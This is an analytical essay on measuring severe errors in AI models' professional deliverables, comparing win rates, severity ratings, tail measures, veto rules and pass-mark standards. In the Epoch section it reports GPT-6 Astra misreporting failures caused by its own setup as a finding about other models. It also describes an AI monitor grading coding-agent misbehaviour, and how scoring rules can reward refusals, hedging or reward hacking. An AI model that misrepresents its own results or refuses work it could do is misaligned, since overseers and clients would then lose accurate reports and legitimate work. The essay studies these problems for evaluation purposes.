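A more moderate position is to keep the expert vote and also report how often the work is unusable or dangerous. A vote can summarize everything a client values in a piece of work, but the client also needs to know how often the work would do damage if someone used it as delivered. Some clinical researchers also recommend separating preference from safety.

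A separate count also avoids most of the problem of inventing weights, such as choosing between −100 and −100,000 for a wrong dose. Someone still has to decide which errors are severe, but readers can check a written threshold against examples. Because the count stays outside the win rate, no single score penalizes the same error twice.

### How experts re-rated GPT-5's losing work

OpenAI has tried a version of this. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the relevant occupations to sort GPT-5's losing GDPval deliverables into four categories.

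| Rating | Meaning | Examples | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used in real life | Insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud, suggesting actions that cause physical harm | About 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | Rambling nonsense, irrelevant or incoherent answers | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was stronger | Less helpful detail than the human's version | About 48% |
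| Model better | The new expert disagreed with the original grader | None given | About 23% |

The text of the paper gives 29% for bad and catastrophic work together, so the 26% and 48% come from subtraction.

The catastrophic category is broad enough to include both a rude email and a wrong diagnosis, but where some costly mistakes belong is unclear. Suppose a financial model is coherent and well presented but contains a wrong formula that would lose the client a million dollars. The model isn't nonsense, and it isn't dangerous in the way a wrong diagnosis is. One expert might call it catastrophic and another bad, while a third who never traced the formula would call it acceptable. Such errors are a realistic risk in a benchmark that covers accountants and financial analysts.

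### From losing work to all work

The percentage of a model's losses that are catastrophic is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model lost. If 6% of a model's losses are catastrophic but it loses only 10% of the time, catastrophic failures make up 0.6% of its work. Only 3% of GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, but it lost much more often, so catastrophic failures made up a larger share of its work.

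The news site Aigazine gives 38.8% as the share of comparisons that GPT-5 won or tied, which means it lost about 61%. Multiplying by that share gives

catastrophic: 0.61 × 3% ≈ 1.8% of all deliverables

bad or catastrophic: 0.61 × 29% ≈ 18% of all deliverables

A firm that used 1,000 such deliverables without checking them would therefore get about 18 catastrophic ones and about 160 others that were unfit for use. If the 39.0% in the GDPval paper's appendix counts wins but not ties, GPT-5 lost somewhat less than 61%, but even a 55% loss rate would put the catastrophic share at about 1.7%.

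### What the 1.8% leaves out

These figures are not full severe-failure rates, because nobody rated the severity of errors in the 39% of work that won or tied. If that work had no catastrophic errors, the overall rate is 1.8%. If such errors were as common there as in the losing work, it is 3%. For a plausible figure in between, we can assume that a second expert would overturn 23% of the wins and ties, just as second experts overturned 23% of the losses. About 9% of all deliverables would then join the losing group, and if they had the same mix of errors as the confirmed losses, catastrophic work would rise to about 2.2% of the total and bad or catastrophic work to about 21%.

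The experts didn't rate the severity of errors in the human work, so we can't compare the 1.8% with a human rate. That rate would be alarming if professionals made such errors in one deliverable in 1,000, but reassuring if they made them in one in 30. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis doesn't allow for the human deliverable being undesirable too.

The severity ratings also cover only GPT-5, and its mix of failures is a poor guide to other models. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted failures into types using graders' written reasons, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted a requested deliverable in 7.78% of samples and Grok 4 in 6.01%, compared with 1.36% for GPT-5. A missing file makes the work unusable, but it is rarely dangerous because the client notices at once. Gemini's losses may therefore include more bad work than GPT-5's without including more catastrophic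 work. The failure types aren't enough to determine whether this is true, and together they cover at most 18% of GPT-5's samples, less than a third of the share of samples it lost.

The ratings are uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% reversal rate roughly matches how often their graders disagreed in the main test. When experts reverse a basic verdict about which work is better in nearly a quarter of cases, a category with only 3% of ratings needs particular care. If experts wrongly called one in 50 harmless deliverables catastrophic, those false alarms alone would account for about two of the three percentage points. Missed catastrophic errors would make the figure too low. Patwardhan and colleagues don't say how many experts rated each deliverable, so readers can't tell whether the catastrophic ratings were unanimous.

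The form of the question may also have influenced the answers. The rating options refer to "the model completion" and "the human completion", so the experts probably knew which was which. One option was to disagree with the original grader, so they probably knew the verdict as well. The options also mix severity with preference, so an expert who thought GPT-5's work was dangerous but still better than the human's could not record both opinions.

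### Why a higher win rate doesn't settle the matter

Newer models may not have largely solved this problem, even though they lose few comparisons. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, which means it lost 15.1%. If 3% of those losses were catastrophic, catastrophic failures would make up only about 0.5% of all its work.

That estimate assumes that the mix of losses has stayed the same and that wins and ties contain no catastrophic errors, and either assumption could be wrong. Developers may find it easier to fix ugly slides than subtle errors of judgement, which would make a larger share of the remaining losses dangerous. If 12% of GPT-5.5's losses were catastrophic, those losses would make up 1.8% of its work, the same share as for GPT-5. The assumption about wins and ties matters even more, because they now make up most of the work. If just 1.6% of them contained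 a catastrophic error, GPT-5.5's overall rate would again be about 1.8%, even with the old mix of losses.

| Assumption about GPT-5.5 | Catastrophic share of all work |
|---|---|
| 3% of losses, no wins or ties | About 0.5% |
| 3% of losses, 1% of wins and ties | About 1.3% |
| 12% of losses, no wins or ties | About 1.8% |
| 3% of losses, 1.6% of wins and ties | About 1.8% |

A severity rating of GPT-5.5's work would show which of these is closest to the truth, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one for any model since GPT-5. The conference paper repeats the GPT-5 ratings, and the poster by Patwardhan and colleagues has no severity figures. The launch pages for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra don't include any for GDPval, and Newsroom America's report on GPT-6.2 doesn't mention any.

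Without a severe-failure count, a fall in preference is also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2. By the standard Elo formula, judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. Astra used 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less thorough work. But OpenAI had also trained Astra to leave out information that a task didn't need, and the judges may have preferred work that included it. A client would want to know whether the lower score reflected less detailed memos or more dangerous mistakes.

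### A minimal report

OpenAI already publishes failure rates by severity for a different kind of failure, misbehaviour by coding agents. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continued recorded sessions of coding agents working inside the company. Both models started from the same points, and a simulator stood in for outside tools. An AI monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, but nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. A single misbehaviour rate would have shown that GPT-5.5 was slightly worse but not that severe cases were equally rare for both models.

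OpenAI also checked whether the monitor could recognize severe cases. On 21 real transcripts that its researchers had labelled level 3, the monitor assigned at least that level 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure fell to 69%. Misbehaviour by coding agents is different from a wrong dose in a care plan, so these rates don't apply to GDPval. But they show that a developer can publish a severity table with evidence of how well its grader works.

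A report on professional work would need to count deliverables rather than individual claims. In another test in the system card, GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. Someone who relies on a whole report cares more about the second figure.

The table below shows a possible minimal report. The figures are invented for 220 tasks, each with one model deliverable, one human deliverable and one comparison between them. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which allow for chance in a sample of this size.

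| | Model | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 70% (64–76%) | 20% (15–26%) |
| Comparisons tied | 10% (7–15%) | 10% (7–15%) |
| Comparisons lost | 20% (15–26%) | 70% (64–76%) |
| Catastrophic deliverables | 4, or 1.8% (0.7–4.6%) | 2, or 0.9% (0.2–3.3%) |
| Bad deliverables | 18, or 8.2% (5.2–12.6%) | 13, or 5.9% (3.5–9.8%) |
| Usable deliverables | 198, or 90.0% (85.3–93.3%) | 205, or 93.2% (89.1–95.8%) |

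A reader who saw only the model's 80% win-or-tie rate would probably choose the model. The severity rows give a reason to hesitate, since the model produced twice as many catastrophic deliverables. They also show that the evidence for this difference is weak, because the counts are only four and two and the intervals overlap.

The report should also break these results down by field, perhaps with rates by sector. GDPval has too few public tasks per occupation for a meaningful rate, so a developer could instead list every catastrophic deliverable by occupation, with a sentence about what went wrong. Readers could then see whether the four cases came from four different jobs or all from nursing.

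GDPval's graders already do much of the work this requires, because they read both deliverables. If rating the severity of errors in both took another ten minutes per comparison, grading one model would take 330 extra hours, at most a sixth more than it takes now. Graders should vote first, so that the severity question can't affect their preference, and then rate each deliverable on its own. A second expert should check every catastrophic error a grader reports. The developer could then publish the numbers of reported and confirmed catastrophic errors.

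### Will readers ignore the second number?

A severe-failure count is worth publishing even if people quote only the win rate. Headlines already simplify the win rate. Aigazine's text says that GPT-5.2 Thinking "beat or tied" professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, but its headline says only that the model beats them. BusinessGhana's headline, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range*, also compares the model with humans. In that article, OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, suggests that people can use models to offload some of their work. Anyone following that advice would need to know how often the model's work is dangerous. Developers can also leave severity out, as OpenAI did on its later launch pages.

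Patwardhan and colleagues put the GPT-5 ratings in an appendix and expressed them as shares of losing work, so a journalist would have had to find them and convert them to shares of all work. A developer could instead print the severe-failure rate in the same row as the win rate, and reporters might then repeat it. When OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra's score and cost together, Newsroom America repeated both, reporting that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam "at just 5% of the cost". But developers are keener to advertise a low cost than a dangerous error, so they may need pressure from customers or regulators to present severity this way.

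The count would be useful even if no headline mentioned it. Hospitals choosing a model and insurers deciding whether to cover its mistakes read more than the headline, but they can't use a figure the developer never collected. The column for human professionals also guards against headlines that are misleading in the other direction, since a 1.8% rate of catastrophic errors sounds damning when nobody has measured the professionals' rate.

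Choosing between models is harder when one has the higher win rate and the other makes fewer severe errors. Suppose one model wins 85% of comparisons and makes severe errors in 1% of its deliverables, while another wins 80% and makes them in 0.5%. Over 1,000 tasks, the first model provides 50 more wins and five more severe errors, so it is the better choice only if ten extra wins outweigh one extra severe error. A film studio and a hospital would probably judge that differently, and publishing both numbers lets each decide for itself. But anyone who wants a single ranking of models has to decide how many wins outweigh a severe error.

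## The case for severity-weighted scores and tail measures

Some evaluators would decide in advance how much severe failures should count and build that weighting into the main score. Buyers tend to rank models by the first number they see, and developers work hardest on the number they advertise, so a severe-failure rate reported beside the main score may influence neither group. If a wrong dose matters more than an ugly chart, it should lower the main score more.

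There are several ways to account for severity, and they catch different failures. Systems A and B from the earlier example are a good test because both beat the human on 85% of tasks, but 3% of B's deliverables are disasters worth −1,000, while A's are never worth less than 65.

### Penalty points for each error

Translation researchers already score work by the severity of its errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two EU research projects, annotators mark every error in a translation and give each one a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used these penalties:

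| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for annotators to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major: a real translation or grammar error | 5 |
| Minor: a smaller imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral: the annotator's personal preference | 0 |

A segment is roughly a sentence. One with a mistranslation and two awkward phrases scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. A system's score is the average over segments and annotators, and lower is better.

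Freitag and colleagues applied the scheme to the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. For each of two language pairs, professional translators marked ten sets of translations, some by humans and some by machines. The resulting rankings differed greatly from the official ones, which were based on ratings from 0 to 100 by crowd workers for one pair and by researchers and translators for the other. Every human translation ranked above every machine translation. From English to German, one human translation rose from last of ten to third. From Chinese to English, another rose from last of nine to second of ten, while the Chinese company DiDi's system fell from second to ninth.

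The weights explain only part of this change. A separate group of professional translators gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6, without marking errors, and ranked the systems in almost the same order. Much of the change therefore probably came from using professionals. Marking errors did help show where the machines fell short. From English to German, the machines received more than four times as many penalty points as the humans for mistranslations, but only about twice as many for awkward style.

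*Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) describes MQM as the common gold standard in WMT's metrics tasks, where researchers test automatic scoring methods against human judgement. For the 2022 round, 15 professional translators annotated translations in three language pairs.

Many versions of MQM also have a "critical" level above major. Freitag and colleagues left it out because its meaning depends on context and annotators would probably disagree about it. Omitting it is reasonable for news articles, but in a care plan, a fatal dose would get the same penalty as a misspelling that changes a sentence's meaning.

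### Negative points

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, subtracts points for harmful or careless replies. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total. An AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets. As Artificial Analysis describes the scoring,

score = total points of the criteria the reply meets / total positive points available

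Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative points, so a reply that meets one loses points.

*OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, reproduces one of the questions. A user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone, and the user wants to fix their posture. One criterion gives 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture. Another gives 6 points for suggesting less texting and more calls. A third takes off 5 points if the reply doesn't say to seek professional help should headaches, tingling or weakness worsen, or numbness develop. With only these three criteria, the scores would be:

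| Reply contains | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Posture advice, texting tip and warning | 15 / 15 | 100% |
| Posture advice and texting tip | (15 − 5) / 15 | 67% |
| Posture advice and warning | 9 / 15 | 60% |
| Posture advice only | (9 − 5) / 15 | 27% |

The reply without the warning scores higher than the reply without the texting tip. The full rubric may have more criteria, so real scores could differ. But negative points don't guarantee that the safer reply scores higher, because a reply can make up the points it loses for a dangerous omission by being helpful about something else.

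The same can happen with a larger penalty. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, gives 6 points for passing one safety criterion. It deducts 5 for failing that criterion and only 1 for a formatting failure. These weights are meant to keep a well-formatted but dangerous response from scoring well. But raw totals run from −58 to 92, and the final percentage is (raw + 58) / 150. A response that failed only this safety criterion would lose 11 of 150 points and score about 93%. WHBench counts responses of 80% or more as correct, so a dangerous response could pass easily unless the same error also lost points on other criteria.

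HealthBench Professional uses the same kind of scoring for 525 conversations with clinicians, covering consultations, writing and research. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* listed 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 without that product's additions, and 43.7 for replies written by physicians. The top score was 62.7, for a system called MDIA. On average, the AI systems' replies met the rubrics' criteria more fully than the physicians' did, but these scores don't show whether ChatGPT gave dangerous replies less often than the physicians did.

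### The worst of several answers

An average can also hide occasional terrible answers from a model that usually answers a question well. To expose them, evaluators can ask the same question several times and keep the lowest score, a measure called worst-of-k, where k is the number of answers. OpenAI included such a test when it launched HealthBench, The Decoder reported.

Suppose a model has answered a question n times, and its scores from lowest to highest are s₁ to sₙ. If an evaluator draws k of these answers at random without replacement, the expected lowest score is

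worst-of-k = Σᵢ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages this over all the questions.

Suppose nine of ten answers score 0.8 and one scores 0. A random draw of k of them includes the zero with probability k/10, so the expected lowest score is 0.8 × (1 − k/10). That gives 0.72 for one answer, 0.40 for five and 0 for ten. A second model that scored 0.72 every time would have the same average, but its lowest score across ten answers would still be 0.72.

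Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, tested six models on 60 medical cases, with ten answers to each. When they counted only the worst of the ten answers, MedGPT's score fell by about a third and DeepSeek-R1's fell to about 0.4. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by two-thirds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 0.1. Some of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, so MedGPT's first place needs independent confirmation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports a similar drop of a third in worst-case scores on HealthBench. These models are all old now, and the drops may be smaller for current ones. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses the same procedure on 74 dental cases.

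When answers are either right or wrong, worst-of-k is the chance that all k are right. Artificial Analysis uses this as the headline score for AA-AnalystAgent, a test with 80 data-analysis questions. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all five attempts. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of being right, the model would get credit for about 59% of the questions (0.9⁵). Artificial Analysis reasons that an analyst is useful only if people can rely on the answers without rechecking them.

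Worst-of-k detects inconsistency between runs, which is only one source of severe errors. If system B has a 3% chance of disaster each time it attempts any task, ten runs will produce at least one disaster on about 26% of tasks. But if its disasters always fall on the same 3% of tasks, perhaps because it has one drug's maximum dose wrong, ten runs will still find disasters on only 3%. *CARM* (2026), a paper on training language models, also warns against using worst-of-k to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attacks.

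### The average of the worst 5%

Expected shortfall looks for the worst results across all tasks, so it includes tasks that a model always gets wrong. For the worst fraction α of deliverables, it is

ES(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α Q(u) du

where Q(u) is the quantile function. Q(0.05), for instance, is the worth of the deliverable 5% of the way up from the bottom. With a finite set of deliverables, an evaluator can simply sort them from worst to best and average the worst 5%.

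Every deliverable in system A's worst 5% is worth 65, so its expected shortfall is 65. In system B's worst 5%, three of every five deliverables are disasters, which gives

(3 × (−1,000) + 2 × 65) / 5 = −574

Expected shortfall differs by 639 points between the two systems, but the 5th percentile is 65 for both. A percentile depends only on where the tail begins, while expected shortfall also depends on how bad the results in the tail are.

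The choice of 5% affects the result, though. B's expected shortfall is −1,000 for the worst 1%, −574 for the worst 5% and −148 for the worst 15%. For the worst 100%, it is the mean, 41.55. An evaluator could publish several of these values to avoid relying on one cutoff.

Expected shortfall also requires a numerical value for every deliverable, or at least for the worst ones. It is a standard measure of risk in finance, where losses are in dollars. Some professional errors also have a dollar cost, such as a wrong formula in a financial model, but a patient's injury has no agreed dollar value. The −574 figure depends almost entirely on valuing a disaster at −1,000.

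### Comparing the gravest errors first

Clinical trials offer a way to put severity first without assigning it a numerical weight. In 2012, the statistician Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio for trials that track several outcomes, such as death and hospital admission. Researchers first compare a treated patient with an untreated one on death. If they tie, researchers compare their hospital admissions. The win ratio is the number of comparisons the treated patients win divided by the number they lose.

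Graders comparing two professional deliverables could first check whether only one contains a catastrophic error. If so, the other wins. If not, they could check whether only one is unfit for use, and use their overall preference if that doesn't decide it either.

Suppose a model wins 85 of 100 ordinary comparisons with professionals' work and loses 15. In six of its wins, only the model's work contains a catastrophic error, and in one of its losses, only the professional's does. A severity-first comparison reverses all seven results, leaving the model with 80 wins and 20 losses. Its win ratio falls from 85/15 ≈ 5.7 to 80/20 = 4.

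*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to medical answers. Clinicians chose the better of two answers and also scored each from −2 to 2 on harmlessness and on accuracy. If a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher on either criterion, Elhassan and colleagues reversed the vote before fitting Bradley–Terry scores. This can reverse a clinician's vote for the less harmful of two good answers because the other scored 2 for accuracy rather than 1, so the correction isn't strictly severity-first. A stricter version would compare the answers for serious harm first and use accuracy only to break ties.

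A severity-first comparison helps when dangerous work would otherwise win. It doesn't separate systems A and B, because B's disastrous deliverables already lose, so both systems still have 85 wins for every 15 losses. The severity step also decides few comparisons when severe errors are rare. If a model makes catastrophic errors in 3% of its deliverables and professionals independently make them in 1%, that step settles only about 4% of comparisons. Evaluators would need to publish its results separately for readers to notice them.

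### A veto

A stricter rule gives no credit to work that contains a severe error. Artificial Analysis uses such a rule in AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 tasks in simulated business software. Each task has objectives that the model should complete and guardrails that it mustn't break. A model that completes six of ten objectives without breaking a guardrail scores 60%, while one that completes all ten but breaks a guardrail scores 0. Similarly, FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to open-source software, gives a change 0 if it fails any check marked as blocking, however good the rest of the code is.

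A veto solves the problem in the neck-pain example, because extra helpfulness can't compensate for a dangerous error in the same reply. But good work on other tasks can still compensate for the error in the system's average. If an evaluator scores system B's disasters as 0 instead of −1,000, B's average is 0.85 × 75 + 0.12 × 65 = 71.55, only slightly below A's 73.5. The table compares the two systems on each measure. For worst-of-ten, each system's good and bad results are assumed to occur at random on every run.

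| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 85% | 85% |
| Severity-first win ratio | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average score with a veto | 73.5 | 71.55 |
| Average worth | 73.5 | 41.55 |
| Worst-of-ten | 67 | −213 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 65 | −574 |

Only the last three measures separate the systems clearly, and all three use the −1,000. An evaluator who wants to avoid that number could instead apply the veto to the whole system, rejecting any model whose severe-failure rate exceeds a stated limit.

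Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose something close to this for AI agents, which act through software and can do damage directly. They score safety as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of tasks with a violation

A violation might be an unauthorized change to an account or a wrong refund. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. An agent with low-severity violations on 10% of tasks scores 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent with high-severity violations on 2.5% of tasks gets the same score, although most companies would probably prefer the first agent.

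Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall reliability score because they consider safety violations a "tail phenomenon" that averaging would obscure. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In simulated customer service, the newest models had the fewest violations and high-severity ones were rare, with wrong charges and refunds the most common type. The test had only 26 tasks, each run five times, and an AI judge assessed the violations, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters. But the proposal shows that people can favor severity weights without wanting them in the overall score.

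### Weights can reverse a ranking

The main objection to severity weights is that they are value judgements, and different judgements can produce different rankings. The translation results provide a real example. From Chinese to English, the system from the phone maker OPPO scored 5.20 in penalties and the one from the research group THUNLP scored 5.34, so OPPO's ranked higher. OPPO's had fewer major errors, but THUNLP's had fewer minor ones. Reducing the penalty for a major error from 5 to 1 changes the scores to

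OPPO: 4.41/5 + 0.81 ≈ 1.69

THUNLP: 4.61/5 + 0.75 ≈ 1.67

and THUNLP's system moves ahead. The order changes once a major error counts for less than about 1.5 minor ones, which few translators would accept. A less extreme change affects another pair. From English to German, the eTranslation system narrowly beat Tencent's with a major penalty of 5. At about 10, which is the penalty the MQM standard recommends, the two are level, and above that Tencent's leads.

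Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error relative to a minor one, and chose 5 because it offered the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. This is a sensible way to choose a weight for research, but it doesn't measure how much harm each error does, so a hospital couldn't use the weight to decide how many awkward sentences are as bad as one wrong dose.

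Medical weights are open to similar criticism. *GAPS* (2025), a rival benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. GAPS instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines. That gives its criteria a clearer basis in evidence, but evidence about which treatment works can't settle how many incomplete answers are as bad as one fatal one. Wang, Tang and colleagues gave the job to a committee of seven senior clinicians, three medical informatics experts and two AI specialists. Over three rounds, the committee gave each of 30 criteria a weight from 1 to 5, and a model's total is

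total = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

This process is more open than one person's guess, but the scale stops at 5, so a case about a fatal drug interaction can count at most five times as much as one about the least important criterion.

People who disagree about the exact weights can still check which conclusions stay the same across a range of them. In the translation data, every human translation scores better than every machine translation for any penalty from 1 to 10 for a major error. Only the order of systems with similar scores changes. A developer could publish its ranking under several sets of weights and say which differences remain under all of them.

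An evaluation could also publish the errors that experts marked. Freitag and colleagues argue that anyone can then compute different scores from the same annotations, depending on which errors matter for their use. A hospital could give wrong doses a very large weight, and an advertising agency could give more weight to awkward style. This is probably the best argument for detailed error annotation, although it is a weaker argument for a single official score.

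### Rare disasters provide little data

Tail measures use only a small part of the data. With one deliverable for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, the worst 5% is 11 deliverables. Each disaster among those 11 would lower system B's estimated expected shortfall by about 97 points. If B had a disaster in 0.3% of its deliverables, there would be a 52% chance that the test contained none. B's estimated expected shortfall would then equal A's.

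Measuring even common errors takes a lot of annotation. Freitag and colleagues estimate that ranking translation systems reliably requires 951 segment ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Severe errors in professional work are rarer, and finding them means checking whole deliverables rather than single sentences.

Defenders can answer that disasters are rare, so any measure that gives them much weight will have this difficulty. For example, the average worth of B's work also depends heavily on how many disasters the test happens to include.

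Evaluators can also test more of the tasks where severe errors are likely, then reduce the weight of those tasks to match how often they occur in practice. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that average scores were 13.3% lower in high-risk cases than in ordinary ones. This approach works only if evaluators can tell in advance which tasks are risky, so an unexpected severe error in a routine task could still go undetected.

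### Rewarding refusals and hedging

A system can avoid severe errors by doing less. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a refusal scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p) × L on average, which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, and with a penalty of 99 it is 99%. Severe penalties can therefore encourage developers to build models that refuse difficult but useful work. Expected shortfall has the same weakness. If an empty file is worth 0, a system that submits only empty files has an expected shortfall of 0, far better than B's −574.

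How a rubric handles penalties can make this worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) modifies HealthBench's scoring so that replies earn points for avoiding each undesirable behaviour, which raises scores generally. If a rubric had 15 points for useful content and 5 for avoiding harmful advice, an empty reply would score 5/20 = 25%, compared with 0 under HealthBench's own formula.

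Hedging is harder to detect than refusal, because a vague report can look finished. Artificial Analysis therefore measures both accuracy and completeness in MLCR-AA, a test on long medical records. An answer is accurate if at least two of three AI judges find no claim that contradicts the record. It is complete if at least two find that it covers every part of the question, reaches the right conclusion and names the relevant gaps in the record. Saying very little makes it easier to be accurate but harder to be complete. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists GPT-6.2 Sol as the most accurate, at 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the most complete, at 64.8%. No model is in the top three on both measures. That doesn't prove that the most accurate models are hedging, but it does mean that a buyer who looked at only one measure would choose a different model depending on which one it was.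 The main score counts an answer only if most judges find it both accurate and complete.

Defenders of severity-based scores also point out that refusing is sometimes the right decision. If system B submitted nothing on only the 3% of tasks where it now produces disasters, its average would rise from 41.55 to 71.55 and its expected shortfall from −574 to 26. A client would be much better off. The score should reward such refusals but discourage a model from refusing work it could do well.

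One solution is to treat a harmful omission as an error. The medical benchmark NOHARM does this, and so does HealthBench when a reply leaves out warning signs. Another is to penalize padding. HealthBench's length-adjusted score falls by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so 1,000 characters of unnecessary caveats beyond that limit lower the score by about 6 points. A necessary warning that makes the reply longer can also lower the score, unless the rubric gives enough credit for it.

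The right penalty for a refusal depends on the work. An empty file does little harm if a colleague can do the task tomorrow, but it could be catastrophic if a patient needs treatment now. To penalize omissions fairly, an evaluator must first decide what a competent professional would have included.

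## The case for a fixed professional standard

An evaluator can decide what a competent professional would include and use that as a pass mark. Supporters of a fixed standard think it is more useful to know whether a client or employer would accept the work than whether it beats someone else's version, because that version may be unusable too.

The evaluator estimates P(X ≥ c), the chance that the model's work reaches a fixed standard c, instead of P(X > Y), the chance that it is worth more than the professional's. Weak work by the professional therefore no longer helps the model, and two contracts that omit the same liability clause both fail if the standard requires that clause.

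Acceptance is also a stricter test than a set of partial checks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Research Update* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38% of software tasks. METR's staff reviewed some of the code by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without changes. The model is long out of date, but code from newer models can still pass its tests without being ready to merge.

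### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a first attempt to apply this kind of standard to Epoch's own jobs. The researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks that people had done there, graded the results by personal judgement, and found that the agents failed all three.

Epoch ran a larger test in October 2026, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. It attempted each task once without human help, and Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees.

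Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count even the best results in *We tried to automate Epoch* as failures. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average, but only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if an employee had produced it. Somebody would have to find and fix each mistake before using the work. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because the items they meet may be the easy ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

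GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is the clearest example of why the missing items matter. Astra was evaluating other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can process or produce, so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities, when its own setup had caused them. Every number in such a write-up could be correct, and a reader who didn't check the setup would still come away believing something false about the models. Fable 5.1's failure on a design task was much more visible. It crammed too much information into a chart, which a designer would notice immediately.

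Epoch tested six models again in November, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

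A demanding pass mark tends to produce results like this, where a model averages 82% but completes no tasks. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.65. It will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 0.82, it will do so about 14% of the time, so failing every task in a small set would still be unsurprising. Real rubric items aren't independent, but the example shows how much a model can improve before it passes anything. Someone who saw only the number of tasks passed in November would have missed Fable 5.2's lead.

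The choice of tasks also affects that number. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the number of tasks passed will stay near zero however much work Epoch hands over to models.

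### Would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies an acceptance standard to freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced it as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. Its 240 projects come from platforms such as Upwork and include architecture, video editing, jewelry design, data analysis and game development. According to Scale AI, the projects took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and had an average price of $632.60. A few large projects raise both averages, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

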